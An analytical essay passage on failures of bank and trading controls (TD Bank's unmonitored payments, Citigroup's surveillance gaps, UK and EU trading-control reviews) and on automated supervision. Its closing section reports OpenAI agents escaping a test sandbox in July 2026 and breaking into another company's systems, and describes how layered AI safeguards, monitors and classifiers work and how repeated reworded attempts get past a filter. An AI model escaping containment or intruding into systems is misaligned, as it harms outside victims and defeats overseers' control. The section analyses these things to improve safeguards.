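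TD also had rules that could hardly ever trigger. In 2020, it added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two rules designed for wire transfers. The rules flagged personal accounts that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD limited a customer's Zelle payments to $10,000 in 30 days. The bank expected fewer than ten Zelle alerts a month, although the service carried $75 billion between 2017 and 2023.

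Another rule flagged large cash deposits by businesses. TD switched it off in 2011, intending to adjust it and turn it back on, but left it off until late 2022. In 2021 and 2022, a group posing as jewellery dealers deposited more than $122 million in cash into one account without triggering an alert. The Justice Department calculated that the disabled rule would have produced about 161 alerts.

Some of the laundering was obvious without software. Da Ying Sze, who later pleaded guilty, moved about $474 million through TD with the help of accomplices, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day. He gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards. When one branch employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." Branch staff sent reports to the anti-money-laundering team, but the team was short-staffed and told several branches to stop reporting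 customers it already knew about. Some employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. TD eventually reported Sze's network to the authorities but left out Sze himself and about 30 percent of the suspicious activity.

### Holding down the cost

TD expected every department to keep its budget flat, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 percent. The group's head of anti-money-laundering acknowledged a "historical underspend" in a 2019 email to the executive responsible for the budget, but the US budget stayed roughly flat.

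Each new rule meant more alerts and more analysts to review them. The Justice Department found that TD added no rules from at least 2014 until late 2022, though FinCEN dates some additions as late as 2015. TD removed at least nine rules over the same period. When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms, and staff could remove countries from the list but not add any.

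Employees proposed monitoring domestic ACH payments in 2012, but an executive refused. Others raised the gap again in 2019 and 2020. The officer in charge of TD's compliance with US money-laundering law knew by 2017 that analysts did not usually monitor cheques. An internal assessment that year correctly reported that TD was not monitoring domestic ACH payments. Later assessments wrongly reported that the software covered them, and nobody had tested which payments reached it.

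It is less clear how much the directors knew. They heard about some of the auditors' and regulators' criticism, and knew that the anti-money-laundering team was short of staff. But FinCEN found no evidence that anyone had told them about the gaps in monitoring until late in the period. TD's internal auditors had found an outdated country list and overdue reviews of the rules, but these faults were much smaller than the failure to monitor the missing payments.

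### What TD's supervisors missed

FinCEN and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already fined TD $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report a Ponzi scheme in time. The OCC then told the bank to improve how it developed monitoring rules.

In 2015, the OCC asked TD to monitor high-risk customers more closely. TD began designing new rules, then shelved them for lack of staff and money. During examinations in 2017, 2018 and 2019, TD told the OCC that the rules were in development, but it never introduced them. In 2021, executives told the OCC that TD was monitoring Zelle, but that monitoring relied on the two rules that could hardly ever trigger. An examiner who asked how many Zelle alerts those rules had produced might have discovered the weakness right away.

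The full size of the gap became clear in 2023, when TD was preparing to replace its monitoring software. An outside consultant warned that the new system would cover many more payments and produce many more alerts. "WOW, there is a significant difference," a senior manager wrote that August. Over the next six months, executives saw at least four presentations comparing the two systems, but they neither closed the gap nor told regulators. TD began to act only after a regulator learned of the problem, apparently in early 2024.

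Supervisors therefore missed the main gap for about 12 years, even though the OCC examined TD regularly and repeatedly criticised its monitoring. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) describes "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" at TD but does not explain why OCC examiners did not find them sooner.

Criminal investigators found some of the launderers before TD did. They alerted the bank to the supposed jewellery dealers in April 2022, after the group had moved nearly $120 million. TD identified five employees who had helped another laundering network only after police arrested the first of them in October 2023. The bank did not voluntarily report its wrongdoing. Agents from the IRS, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal deposit insurer's inspector general led the investigation, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*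 (2024).

TD paid a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and forfeited $452 million. FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.3 billion, the OCC $450 million and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million. The OCC and Federal Reserve penalties count towards the larger amounts (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), so the total was at most about $3.2 billion. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreement but neither admitted nor denied the regulators' other findings.

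Regulators also capped the assets of TD's US banks at $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). The OCC (2024) can lower the cap if TD takes too long to comply, and the board must certify certain matters before the bank pays dividends. The cap may change behavior more than the fines, because TD let its business outgrow its controls and now cannot expand that way until it fixes them.

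### Citigroup's missing surveillance

Citigroup's London brokerage, where the mistaken basket of 2022 originated, had similar gaps in its software for detecting insider dealing and market manipulation. An EU regulation that took effect in July 2016 required it to monitor all its orders and trades for signs of abuse. The brokerage did not compare its surveillance with its risks until January 2018. It then found that the surveillance covered all 20 of the most serious risks, but missed 35 of the 74 in the next tier and 87 of the 148 in the tier below.

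The FCA warned Citigroup in January 2015 that its plan to extend automated surveillance beyond shares was unsystematic. In 2016, an outside reviewer hired by Citigroup reported that the surveillance did not cover all the risks in the new regulation. That October, the brokerage's board heard that the work was complete, although two compliance teams were still arguing over a list of the gaps. Citigroup set aside $230,000 for improvements in 2016 and $600,000 in 2017, but spent none of it because nobody had finished the list. It spent about $14.5 million on the work in 2018.

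In April 2017, the FCA asked how the work was going, and Citigroup wrongly replied that the risk assessments for another project covered the new regulation. Compliance staff reported the problem internally that autumn, and Citigroup told the FCA in November. The FCA had foreseen the weakness but had missed the actual gaps for almost 17 months. It fined Citigroup £12,553,800 in August 2022. The FCA did not say whether any market abuse had gone undetected, which would be hard to establish because the missing surveillance was the usual way to find it.

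### When the harm falls on others

The failure of a trading limit is usually obvious. Knight's managers could not overlook their unconnected limit once the losses began. When a bank's screening fails, the harm falls mostly on outsiders, such as victims of the crimes that produced the money, while the bank keeps the customer's fees and deposits. TD's sales staff wrote that cash was what made the supposed jewellery dealers "so lucrative". TD also saved on analysts, and estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts from its new system.

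The argument that firms will fix bad controls to protect their own money is therefore much weaker for screening than for trading. In 2021, TD's managers said they would add no new rules without an "exposed risk or regulatory need". This is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of outside action influenced what the bank spent. It also helps explain why supervisors' failure to ask the right questions did so much harm.

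Insiders can still find silent faults, as they did at all three banks. Starling repaired its software within two weeks of discovering the problem, so a silent fault can be fixed quickly once someone with enough authority takes it seriously. TD's employees understood their gap for more than a decade but could not get the money to close it, so better technical knowledge inside the bank would not have solved the problem.

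Supervisors could have found the largest gaps without reviewing any alerts. The OCC could have asked TD how many payments it processed in a month and how many its software checked. The FCA could have asked Starling to enter a name from the sanctions list as a test customer. Of the 3,088 names on the list, 3,049 would have produced no alert.

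## The UK's 2025 review of ten trading firms: what supervisors expect

The fines at Citigroup, Starling and TD followed serious failures. The FCA's August 2025 review gives a better picture of ordinary controls because it covers ten firms that the FCA was not punishing. All ten were principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and do much of the buying and selling in busy markets. The FCA concluded that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and found most of the weaknesses in the staff, documents and tests around those controls.

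### What RTS 6 requires

The FCA assessed the firms against regulatory technical standard 6 (RTS 6), an EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. The table lists the main duties under RTS 6, taken from the FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before using an algorithm | Test it away from live trading, get approval from a designated person, and limit its orders, positions and trading venues |
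| On each order | Apply limits on price, value, quantity and message numbers |
| During trading | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel any or all open orders at once |
| After trading | Compare its records with those of venues and brokers, and look for signs of manipulation |
| Every year | Assess its own compliance, and test its systems at twice the busiest levels of the past six months |

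RTS 6 lists more controls than the US rule, which doesn't mention message limits or kill switches. RTS 6 also requires a throttle, which counts how often an algorithm has repeated a strategy and disables the algorithm after a preset number of repeats until a designated employee turns it back on. A throttle set at 1,000 repeats per order could have stopped most of Knight's unwanted trades if Knight had applied it to the router.

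Five-second alerts are useful but too slow to replace hard limits. In the SEC's example of a runaway algorithm, $30 million of orders could go out before the alert had to appear, and someone would still need to read it. RTS 6 therefore requires monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who do not report to that trader. Supervisors and trading venues must be able to reach these staff at all times, and firms must periodically test their contact procedures. The duty to be reachable was already in force in May 2022, when Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges needed several calls to find someone at Citigroup who could explain its selling.

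A firm may release an order that its filter has blocked, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk managers must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. This is much stricter than letting a trader override the filter with a click, though its value depends on how carefully the reviewers check the decision.

For the yearly self-assessment, a firm's risk managers write a validation report with help from technical staff, and tell the compliance department about any faults. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, then check the report, and senior managers approve it. The firm must fix the faults that the report identifies.

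The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the original text of RTS 6, requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work. They must always be able to contact the people who control the kill switch, or have access to it themselves, and they need enough authority to challenge the traders. Staff with only a general understanding may know what to ask the traders but still not notice when an answer is wrong.

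### The PRA's list of controls

The PRA sets out further expectations for banks in supervisory statement SS5/18. The National Law Review's *PRA Publishes Policy and Supervisory Statements on Algorithmic Trading* explains that the statement directly applies only to firms the PRA regulates, such as banks. Most principal trading firms fall outside it, though they may choose to follow it.

The PRA (2018) expects a firm to keep one complete inventory of its algorithms and another of its risk controls. The entry for each control should give the risk it addresses, its place in the system, its current setting, its owner, the people who may change it, and whether it can alter trading or only send an alert. An accurate entry for Knight's 33 Account would have shown that its $2 million limit could neither alter trading nor send an alert.

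An inventory can also help a firm notice a missing control, but only if somebody compares the entries for different desks. If Citigroup had compared its London and New York lists, it would have found the basket limit in only one of them. SS5/18 took effect in June 2018, almost four years before Citigroup's mistaken basket, so a supervisor's written expectation was not enough to make the firm compare them.

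The PRA expects people who did not write an algorithm to test it. A firm should treat a regional version of an existing algorithm as a new one, and should not split a large change into small ones that get lighter checks. It should also measure how quickly its kill switch works.

Supervisors expect risk managers to consider what could happen if many of their firm's trading partners used similar strategies, which relates to the problem behind the crash of May 2010. A firm can do this for its own partners, but it can't see how close others in the market are to their limits.

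The PRA can ask for the inventories at any time, but firms do not have to send them in routinely. An incomplete inventory may therefore go unnoticed, as with American brokers' records.

### How the FCA examined the ten firms

The FCA had told the sector's chief executives in a letter that it would review trading controls. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) dates the letter to August 2023. The FCA chose a mix of ten large, medium and small firms that used algorithms in different ways. It did not choose them because of a public accident, and it did not name them or explain how it had selected them.

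Supervisors asked whether each firm's latest self-assessment covered every part of RTS 6, how good it was, and what evidence supported its conclusions. They then used a data request and meetings to examine some areas more closely.

In September 2025, the FCA released its data request to firms in response to a freedom of information request. The FCA had sent no further data requests since the review, but the review had been published only about a month earlier, so this is weak evidence that the FCA had stopped following up. The FCA did not disclose which kind of attestation it had requested from two of the firms, so it is unclear whether they had to supply evidence of their fixes.

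The FCA's published method does not include tests by the regulator, so its conclusion that every firm had adequate pre-trade controls depends largely on what the firms wrote, showed and told it. The FCA expects firms to set limits at appropriate levels, so its supervisors should have checked the limits as well as whether a filter existed. Because it published none of those limits, outsiders cannot judge whether a filter at any of the ten firms would have stopped the kind of absurd order that Merrill Lynch's would have let through.

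Reading documents is still a sensible way to start, because it takes little effort and can show a supervisor where to test. The method has limits, though. Citigroup's 2021 self-assessment was candid, but its London desk still had no basket limit more than a year later.

### What had improved since 2018

The FCA's previous review, in February 2018, found weaknesses in how firms documented their testing, identified algorithmic trading and considered conduct risks, such as the danger that an algorithm will manipulate or disrupt the market. The 2025 review found that most firms had improved their self-assessments, governance and understanding of the rules. Most also kept complete inventories of their algorithms and clearly defined a material change, meaning one big enough to require new tests.

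Two of the old problems remained at some firms. Some tested their algorithms without a formal written policy, and some paid more attention to conduct risks after trading than during testing. The FCA did not say whether the two reviews covered any of the same firms, so the reviews can't be used to measure how much any individual firm improved.

Compliance staff varied widely in their technical knowledge. At some firms, they knew the algorithms well and questioned developers before release about how a new program would behave in the market. At others, they understood the controls poorly and took little part in important decisions. A compliance officer in that position has to take the word of the people being checked. The better firms avoided this problem, although a small firm may struggle to hire someone who understands both the law and the code.

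Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for each pre-trade control. Others had outdated policies, or inventories that did not name the people allowed to run each algorithm. These faults can slow a repair in an emergency like Knight's, when staff need to know who may change a limit or stop a program.

The quality of testing also differed. The best firms ran simulations often, chose periods of market stress for them, and added new shocks to their test data soon after they happened. Other firms' simulations were unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few kinds of market. Firms that bought algorithms relied on their suppliers' simulations, and some did not understand well how the suppliers had developed the algorithms.

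Firms were generally cautious when they put an algorithm into live trading. They started with small pilot trades, watched them closely and expanded in stages. When they took an established algorithm into a new market, many reviewed it as if it were new. Some also looked for changes that staff should have classed as material but had not. Such a search might have caught Knight's decision in 2005 to move the router's order counter without retesting Power Peg. But some of the ten firms lacked written procedures for releasing algorithms, and some gave their boards no information about releases.

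Surveillance for market abuse had fallen behind at some firms because they had not invested enough in it as their trading grew. In some cases, a few employees had to investigate a large number of alerts. Other firms sensibly checked for careless work by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts again. This can show whether staff are closing alerts too quickly, but it cannot find trades that never produced an alert, which was the larger problem at TD.

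### What a comparison of firms can reveal

Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6 altogether, such as the duties on outsourced technology and compliance training. RTS 6 requires managers to approve these documents and any internal auditors to check them. Anyone inside the firm who did not assume the document was complete could have found the omissions by comparing it with the regulation article by article, without special expertise or secret information.

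Other findings depended on seeing several firms. The FCA found that firms differed significantly in sophistication and compliance, even after it allowed for their size and complexity. A small firm may reasonably write a shorter self-assessment than a large one. But competitors' assessments are confidential, so its managers cannot easily tell whether theirs is short because the business is simple or because they have missed something. A supervisor can compare the assessments of several similar firms and ask why one is much shorter.

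This suggests a sensible division of labour. Firms design and run the controls because they understand their own strategies and can act within microseconds. Supervisors ask for evidence, compare firms and demand fixes. The FCA also published the good practices without naming the firms, so others could copy methods that a trading firm has little reason to share with competitors.

A private auditor with many clients could make some of the same comparisons, but it sees only the firms that hire it and cannot order them to change anything. The supervisor's advantage is greatest at firms that would never hire an auditor, provided the supervisor includes them in its sample.

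### The European exercise on pre-trade controls

The crash that Citigroup caused in May 2022 prompted national supervisors to compare trading controls across more firms. They first sent questionnaires to a sample of EU firms, and in January 2024 ESMA (2024) announced a joint exercise to examine the controls in more detail. It covered how firms set their limits, used hard and soft blocks, monitored trading, and managed controls when they outsourced trading outside the EU.

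ESMA's findings resembled the FCA's. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA did not publish results for individual firms, but it based its February 2026 guidance on the findings.

ESMA (2026) acknowledged that supervisors' practices had also diverged on pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing. One cause was that firms must test each algorithmic trading strategy, but the rules did not define what counts as one. ESMA warned that a firm could treat its trading in many products as a single strategy, or claim to have thousands. The number of strategies could therefore depend more on how a firm defined them than on what its programs did. ESMA now defines a strategy by its trading objective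 and expects it to produce behaviour that supervisors can observe and distinguish.

Some of the guidance addresses the kind of fault that ruined Knight. When a program splits a large order into small ones, the firm should apply limits to both the original order and each small one. It should also check that the small orders do not add up to more than the original, which could happen if the program is stuck in a loop. The SEC had suggested much the same check after Knight's failure in 2012.

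ESMA also expects firms to justify their limits with data and record how often each control triggers. Several soft blocks in a row should alert the staff who monitor trading, which would have been useful when Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once. ESMA recommends that firms consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change.

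A limit on the total value of a basket of different shares would have prevented the crash that led to the exercise, yet the guidance does not mention one. RTS 6 does call for limits on a trader's or desk's exposure where appropriate, and a careful firm might apply one to baskets. But a firm could follow ESMA's advice on splitting orders, check each order in a basket correctly, and still miss their total value. The guidance is also non-binding, and it came almost four years after the crash.

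Changes in the UK have been modest. According to the FCA Handbook, the article on self-assessment was last updated in October 2025, and its current wording differs from the original mainly in its references to other laws. The FCA has also proposed moving RTS 7, the separate standard for trading venues, into its own rulebook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

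The FCA has continued to press firms on their controls without rewriting the main duties. Firms reported 170 operational incidents to it in 2025, and third parties were the root cause of 26 percent, according to *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*, a note by the law firm CMS. Not all of these incidents were trading errors, and reports can rise because firms have become more honest. In November 2026, the FCA again listed trading controls among its concerns in its guidance *Wholesale banks supervision*.

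### The American case for lighter rules

The CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, proposed a much more detailed approach in 2015 but later abandoned it. Regulation Automated Trading would have required some trading firms to register and would have set rules for their testing and pre-trade controls. Firms would also have had to keep their algorithms' source code and let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena.

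Source code was the most contentious part of the plan. Trading firms regard it as their most valuable secret, and they feared that a leak or hack at the CFTC could let competitors copy their strategies. They also objected to losing the legal protection of a subpoena. Other critics argued that detailed technical rules would be expensive and soon out of date. In 2016, the CFTC offered a compromise under which it would need either its commissioners' approval or a subpoena to request code. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who later became the agency's chairman, still opposed the plan, largely because of the source code.

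The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and that December adopted three broad principles for futures exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, and must put all electronic orders through its own pre-trade controls. It must also promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The exchange has considerable freedom to decide how to meet these requirements.

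There is a good case for this approach in futures. A contract such as the E-Mini trades on only one exchange, so that exchange can pause the whole market for it, as it did in May 2010. An exchange can also update its software faster than a government can amend a regulation. Critics of detailed rules can also point to Europe, where firms and supervisors were still interpreting RTS 6 differently years after it took effect.

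There are also persuasive practical objections to routine source-code access. An inspector might have needed weeks to find the flaw in Knight's code, whereas the firm could have demonstrated its account limit in much less time and without revealing trading secrets. Code is more useful after an accident, when investigators know what to look for and can get a subpoena.

Broad principles give a supervisor less to check firms against. The FCA could identify missing parts of a self-assessment because RTS 6 lists what a firm must cover. An exchange that only has to take reasonable measures can defend a wide range of choices, and it earns fees from the trading that a strict limit would block. The CFTC therefore still has to examine whether each exchange's controls work, and it needs staff who can judge whether a limit is reasonable or just suits the exchange.

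## Proposals to build supervision into the system itself

Some researchers want to build systems whose records or code an outsider could check without trusting the firm. This is the best case for replacing much of today's oversight because, if it worked, supervisors would not need to rely on firms' assessments of their own controls or wait years between visits.

### Reading compliance from a shared ledger

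*Embedded supervision* (Auer 2019), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, starts from the cost of reporting. Banks collect data on millions of transactions and send supervisors the totals. More detailed reports cost more, so supervisors accept gaps in the data. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the world's major financial institutions could not work out their total exposure to its many subsidiaries.

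Auer proposes automated supervision for markets that run on a distributed ledger, a single record of trades that many participants hold and update together. Banks would use the ledger to trade tokens, which are digital claims on assets such as bonds or loans. Each entry would contain the terms of the trade, the parties' digital signatures, links to outside information such as credit ratings, and a list of the authorities that may read it. The supervisor's software would calculate what each bank owned and owed and apply the rules, so the bank would not need to file a report. Encryption could let the supervisor see a bank's totals but not its individual trades.

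The main example is the rule that banks must hold enough capital for the risks they take. Suppose a bank has $60 million of capital, $500 million of bonds and $500 million of loans. If the bonds count at 20 percent of their value and the loans count in full, the bank has $600 million of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 10 percent, above the international minimum of 8 percent. A program could recalculate the ratio after every trade.

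A shared record would also have saved investigators much of the work of reconstructing the crash of May 2010, but so would a single exchange holding all the share data. Auer accepts that a central operator could automate a market too, and that a decentralised system is not always more efficient.

### What Auer's design requires

The ledger can record that a token passed from one bank to another, but only the legal system can make the token a valid claim on a building or force a company to pay interest on a bond. Outside information that affects payments, such as an inflation figure, also needs legal backing.

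Entries in the record also have to be final. In Auer's model, independent verifiers approve each new block of trades, and a trader who loses on a contract might bribe them to rewrite the record. The verifiers therefore put up a deposit, which they lose if they approve conflicting versions. The record is safe if the verifiers have more at stake than anyone could gain by undoing it.

Supervision gives firms a further reason to cheat. In Auer's example, a firm could cover a loss with debt at 2 percent, but a capital rule forces it to raise equity at 6 percent, at an extra cost of 4 percent of the loss. Suppose the latest block still has 90 open contracts, each with a possible loss of $1 million. The verifiers need at least $90 million at stake to protect it. If hiding each loss from the supervisor would also save a firm $40,000, the required stake rises to $93.6 million. The supervisor can avoid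 the need for the larger stake by reading the ledger after a delay, because contracts settle while the verifiers' money stays locked up.

These results come from a mathematical model that assumes an upper limit on what a firm could gain from deceiving the supervisor. That limit is fairly easy to estimate for a capital rule but much harder to estimate for money laundering, where a bank might rewrite records to avoid a penalty of billions.

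Auer also wants the system to lower costs for small firms, partly through free, open-source monitoring tools. Boards and senior managers would remain responsible for compliance. They would also have to report whether the firm trades anywhere else, since the ledger contains only the trades made on it. This is a serious limitation, because a perfect record of the payments TD monitored would not have revealed the payments it did not monitor.

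### Choices hidden in the software

A ledger can show that a bank owns $500 million of bonds, but not whether 20 percent is the right weight for their risk. If the bonds are really as risky as the loans, the bank in the example has a ratio of 6 percent and breaks the rule, even though every entry and calculation is correct.

In *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger argues that people may overlook such a problem because compliance software hides choices about risk (Bradley reviewed the article before it appeared in print, in *Better (or Worse?) Risk Management Through Technology*, 2009). Programmers have to turn a broad legal duty into exact instructions, and their choices can then look like technical details. Managers and regulators tend to defer to the output, which may look more certain than the judgments behind it. Merrill Lynch's reviewers deferred to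 the firm's filter in much the same way.

This is a good argument against treating a program's answer as final, but a weaker one against using the program, because a report written by people can hide the same choices. If a supervisor publishes its monitoring code, as Auer's proposal would allow, critics can at least find the 20 percent and dispute it.

### Letting AI do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) also start from cheaper compliance in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. The two lawyers generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that AI systems will do much of the work that regulation requires. An AI system could test another model for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports and answer regulators' questions. Marino and Lane (2026) go further in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*,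 arguing that AI developers can realistically comply only through algorithms that steer a system towards compliance throughout its life.

Lower costs could matter a great deal in banking. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that firms in the US and Canada spend $61 billion a year on financial crime compliance. If AI could have reviewed alerts cheaply, TD would have had less reason to avoid new monitoring rules, but it would still have earned money from the customers who caused the alerts.

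Some costs would remain because AI agents can't guard a data centre, replace tests that need human participants, or shorten a compulsory waiting period. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest writing some AI laws now but delaying their effect until software can do most of the compliance work, a mechanism they call an automatability trigger. They do not conclude that regulation will become unnecessary.

Their example is a law against exporting an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without permission if the model would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect once the government found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, while wrongly clearing no more than 1 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of harmless ones.

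Even with error rates that low, half of the tool's alarms could be false. If 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the tool would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 10 harmless ones. To measure the error rates, regulators would need a set of models whose dangers experts had already established. O'Keefe and Frazier also admit that dangerous models might arrive before the tool does, in which case the law would take effect too late. A trigger therefore suits people who worry more about regulating too early than too late.

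They also propose lighter treatment for firms that properly use an approved tool. Regulators might inspect these firms less often, or presume in an enforcement case that they had complied unless the evidence showed otherwise. A firm would lose this protection if it manipulated the tool or gave it incomplete information. This is a real danger. Their shorter LawAI article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, notes that firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data. Firms can also make honest mistakes, such as the wrong setting in Starling's screening software. Somebody still has to approve the tools and check whether firms have set them up correctly.

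### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

Formal proof comes closest to a control that outsiders can verify. An ordinary test shows only that a program ran without trouble on the inputs tried. Testing every possible ten-byte input, at a million per second, would take about 38 billion years. A formal proof covers every input at once because it is based on a mathematical description of the program and the computer. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms each step.

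Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, which other programs use for common tasks (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote about 180 million lines of proof. No person could read them all, but the proof checker can check them. An outsider with the files could therefore confirm the proofs without trusting Claude or Anthropic, which no self-assessment or attestation allows.

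EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. For those inputs, the program will finish normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The proofs also assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system and of a RISC-V processor. Most personal computers and phones use other processor designs, and the library would need another proof when compiled for them.

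People had largely settled what to prove before Claude began. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The project automatically converted these tests into the statements that Claude had to prove, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The people who wrote the tests had therefore chosen the entry points, and Anthropic and Theorem had chosen to build on their work.

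Trying to prove the code safe also helped find faults. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory. An auditor who read only documents would probably not have found that bug.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

Knight's router did the wrong thing without crashing, so a proof that it could not crash would not have helped. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for such faults, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. It notes that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

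A proof can cover the program's results too, but only if somebody describes the right result. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification, the formal statement of what it must do, requires only that the answer be zero or more. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0 instead of 7. The proof checker accepts the program because 0 meets the specification. A manager who heard only that the program was "verified" would probably trust it more than an untested one.

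Vempaty and colleagues also measured how much AI-written proofs establish. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 solutions to simple coding problems using another team's method, and the checker accepted 99.1 percent. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted solutions came with a proof tied to a definition in the specification, and about 95 percent guaranteed nothing in particular about the result. The original method did not require such guarantees, so these figures reflect the weakness of the label "verified" more than a failing of the AI. Even in the researchers' own system, which required every proof to refer to the specification, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

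Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that the job still needs experts, but Citigroup's error supports their conclusion. Even a correct proof that its order system would never pass on a single order above $2 billion would not have stopped the basket's smaller orders.

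### Which jobs are left

Of the four jobs of oversight, these designs could most change the job of checking that a control works. A supervisor could require a firm to prove that no desk's order system can send out a basket above the firm's limit. Citigroup's London desk could not have supplied that proof. Requiring one would be quicker and more reliable than years of letters about the control environment. Somebody would still have to confirm that the firm was running the program it had proved. Knight's new code, for example, was missing from one of its eight servers.

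A proof can also make software better at stopping bad actions by showing that a block applies to every order, not just the ones tested.

Accountability can be only partly automated. In Auer's proposal, verifiers could lose their deposits on cryptographic evidence alone, without a legal argument about what they had done. This works for false records, which a program can recognise, but it would not penalise an executive who chose a reckless limit and enforced it perfectly.

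People still have to set the limit, and this is harder for AI than for trading. A maximum basket value is a single number that a program can compare with every basket. The export law in O'Keefe and Frazier's example would cover a model that raises an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent. They put the figure in brackets because legislators would have to choose it. Nobody can prove from a model's code whether it passes that threshold, because that depends on what people manage to do with its help.

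## AI safeguards and the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

A broker can protect itself from oversized orders with a single limit on order size, but frontier AI developers have no equivalent limit for dangerous requests or misbehaving models. They instead use several safeguards, each of which may catch what the others miss. An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had monitoring software that might have caught the agents in time, but had not connected it to those tests.

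### Layers of safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as help building a weapon. Separate programs called classifiers filter what users send to the model and what it sends back. Account checks restrict who can use the model's riskiest abilities and let the developer shut out a customer who keeps making forbidden requests.

Agents need more controls because they take actions as well as answer questions. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, its coding product has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. These two responses work like a trading firm's hard and soft blocks.

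Developers test new models in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model's actions can affect. Monitoring software looks for suspicious behaviour, partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. If these controls fail, staff can stop the test or shut down the model, much as a trading firm uses a kill switch.

### Why a trading limit is easier to enforce

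All of a broker's orders leave through its connections to the market, so the broker knows where to put a filter. It can still put the filter in the wrong place, as Knight did when it checked orders before its router multiplied them. By contrast, a frontier model takes in text, images, files and web pages from customers, employees and other agents, and it can act through every tool the developer gives it. A filter on the public product does not cover tests inside the company.

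Classifying a request takes judgement, unlike checking a trade against a size limit, which only compares two numbers. An engineer who has to fix a program and a thief may ask for help finding a flaw in it in exactly the same words. The AI developer therefore chooses how suspicious a request must look before the software blocks it, and a stricter setting turns away more honest users. This makes AI filters more like banks' sanctions screening than pre-trade limits, and as with sanctions screening, the harm from a miss may fall on third parties.

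Pre-trade limits mainly guard against accidents. Citigroup's trader would have wanted the mistaken basket blocked and would not have tried to get around the block. AI safeguards also have to deal with people who want a forbidden answer and can reword the request and try again.

Suppose a filter stops 99.9 percent of harmful attempts, and someone makes 5,000 independent attempts. The chance that the filter stops them all is about 0.7 percent (0.999^5,000), and on average five attempts succeed. A working order-size limit, by contrast, would stop every one of 5,000 oversized orders.

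Other layers can greatly improve these odds. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked attempts, its owner has only about a 1 percent chance of success, though a person with 500 accounts can still make 5,000 attempts. A second filter that also stops 99.9 percent would cut the chance of any success in 5,000 attempts to about 0.5 percent, but only if the two filters fail independently. Citigroup's two checks of the basket's total did not fail independently, because missing market data made both ineffective.

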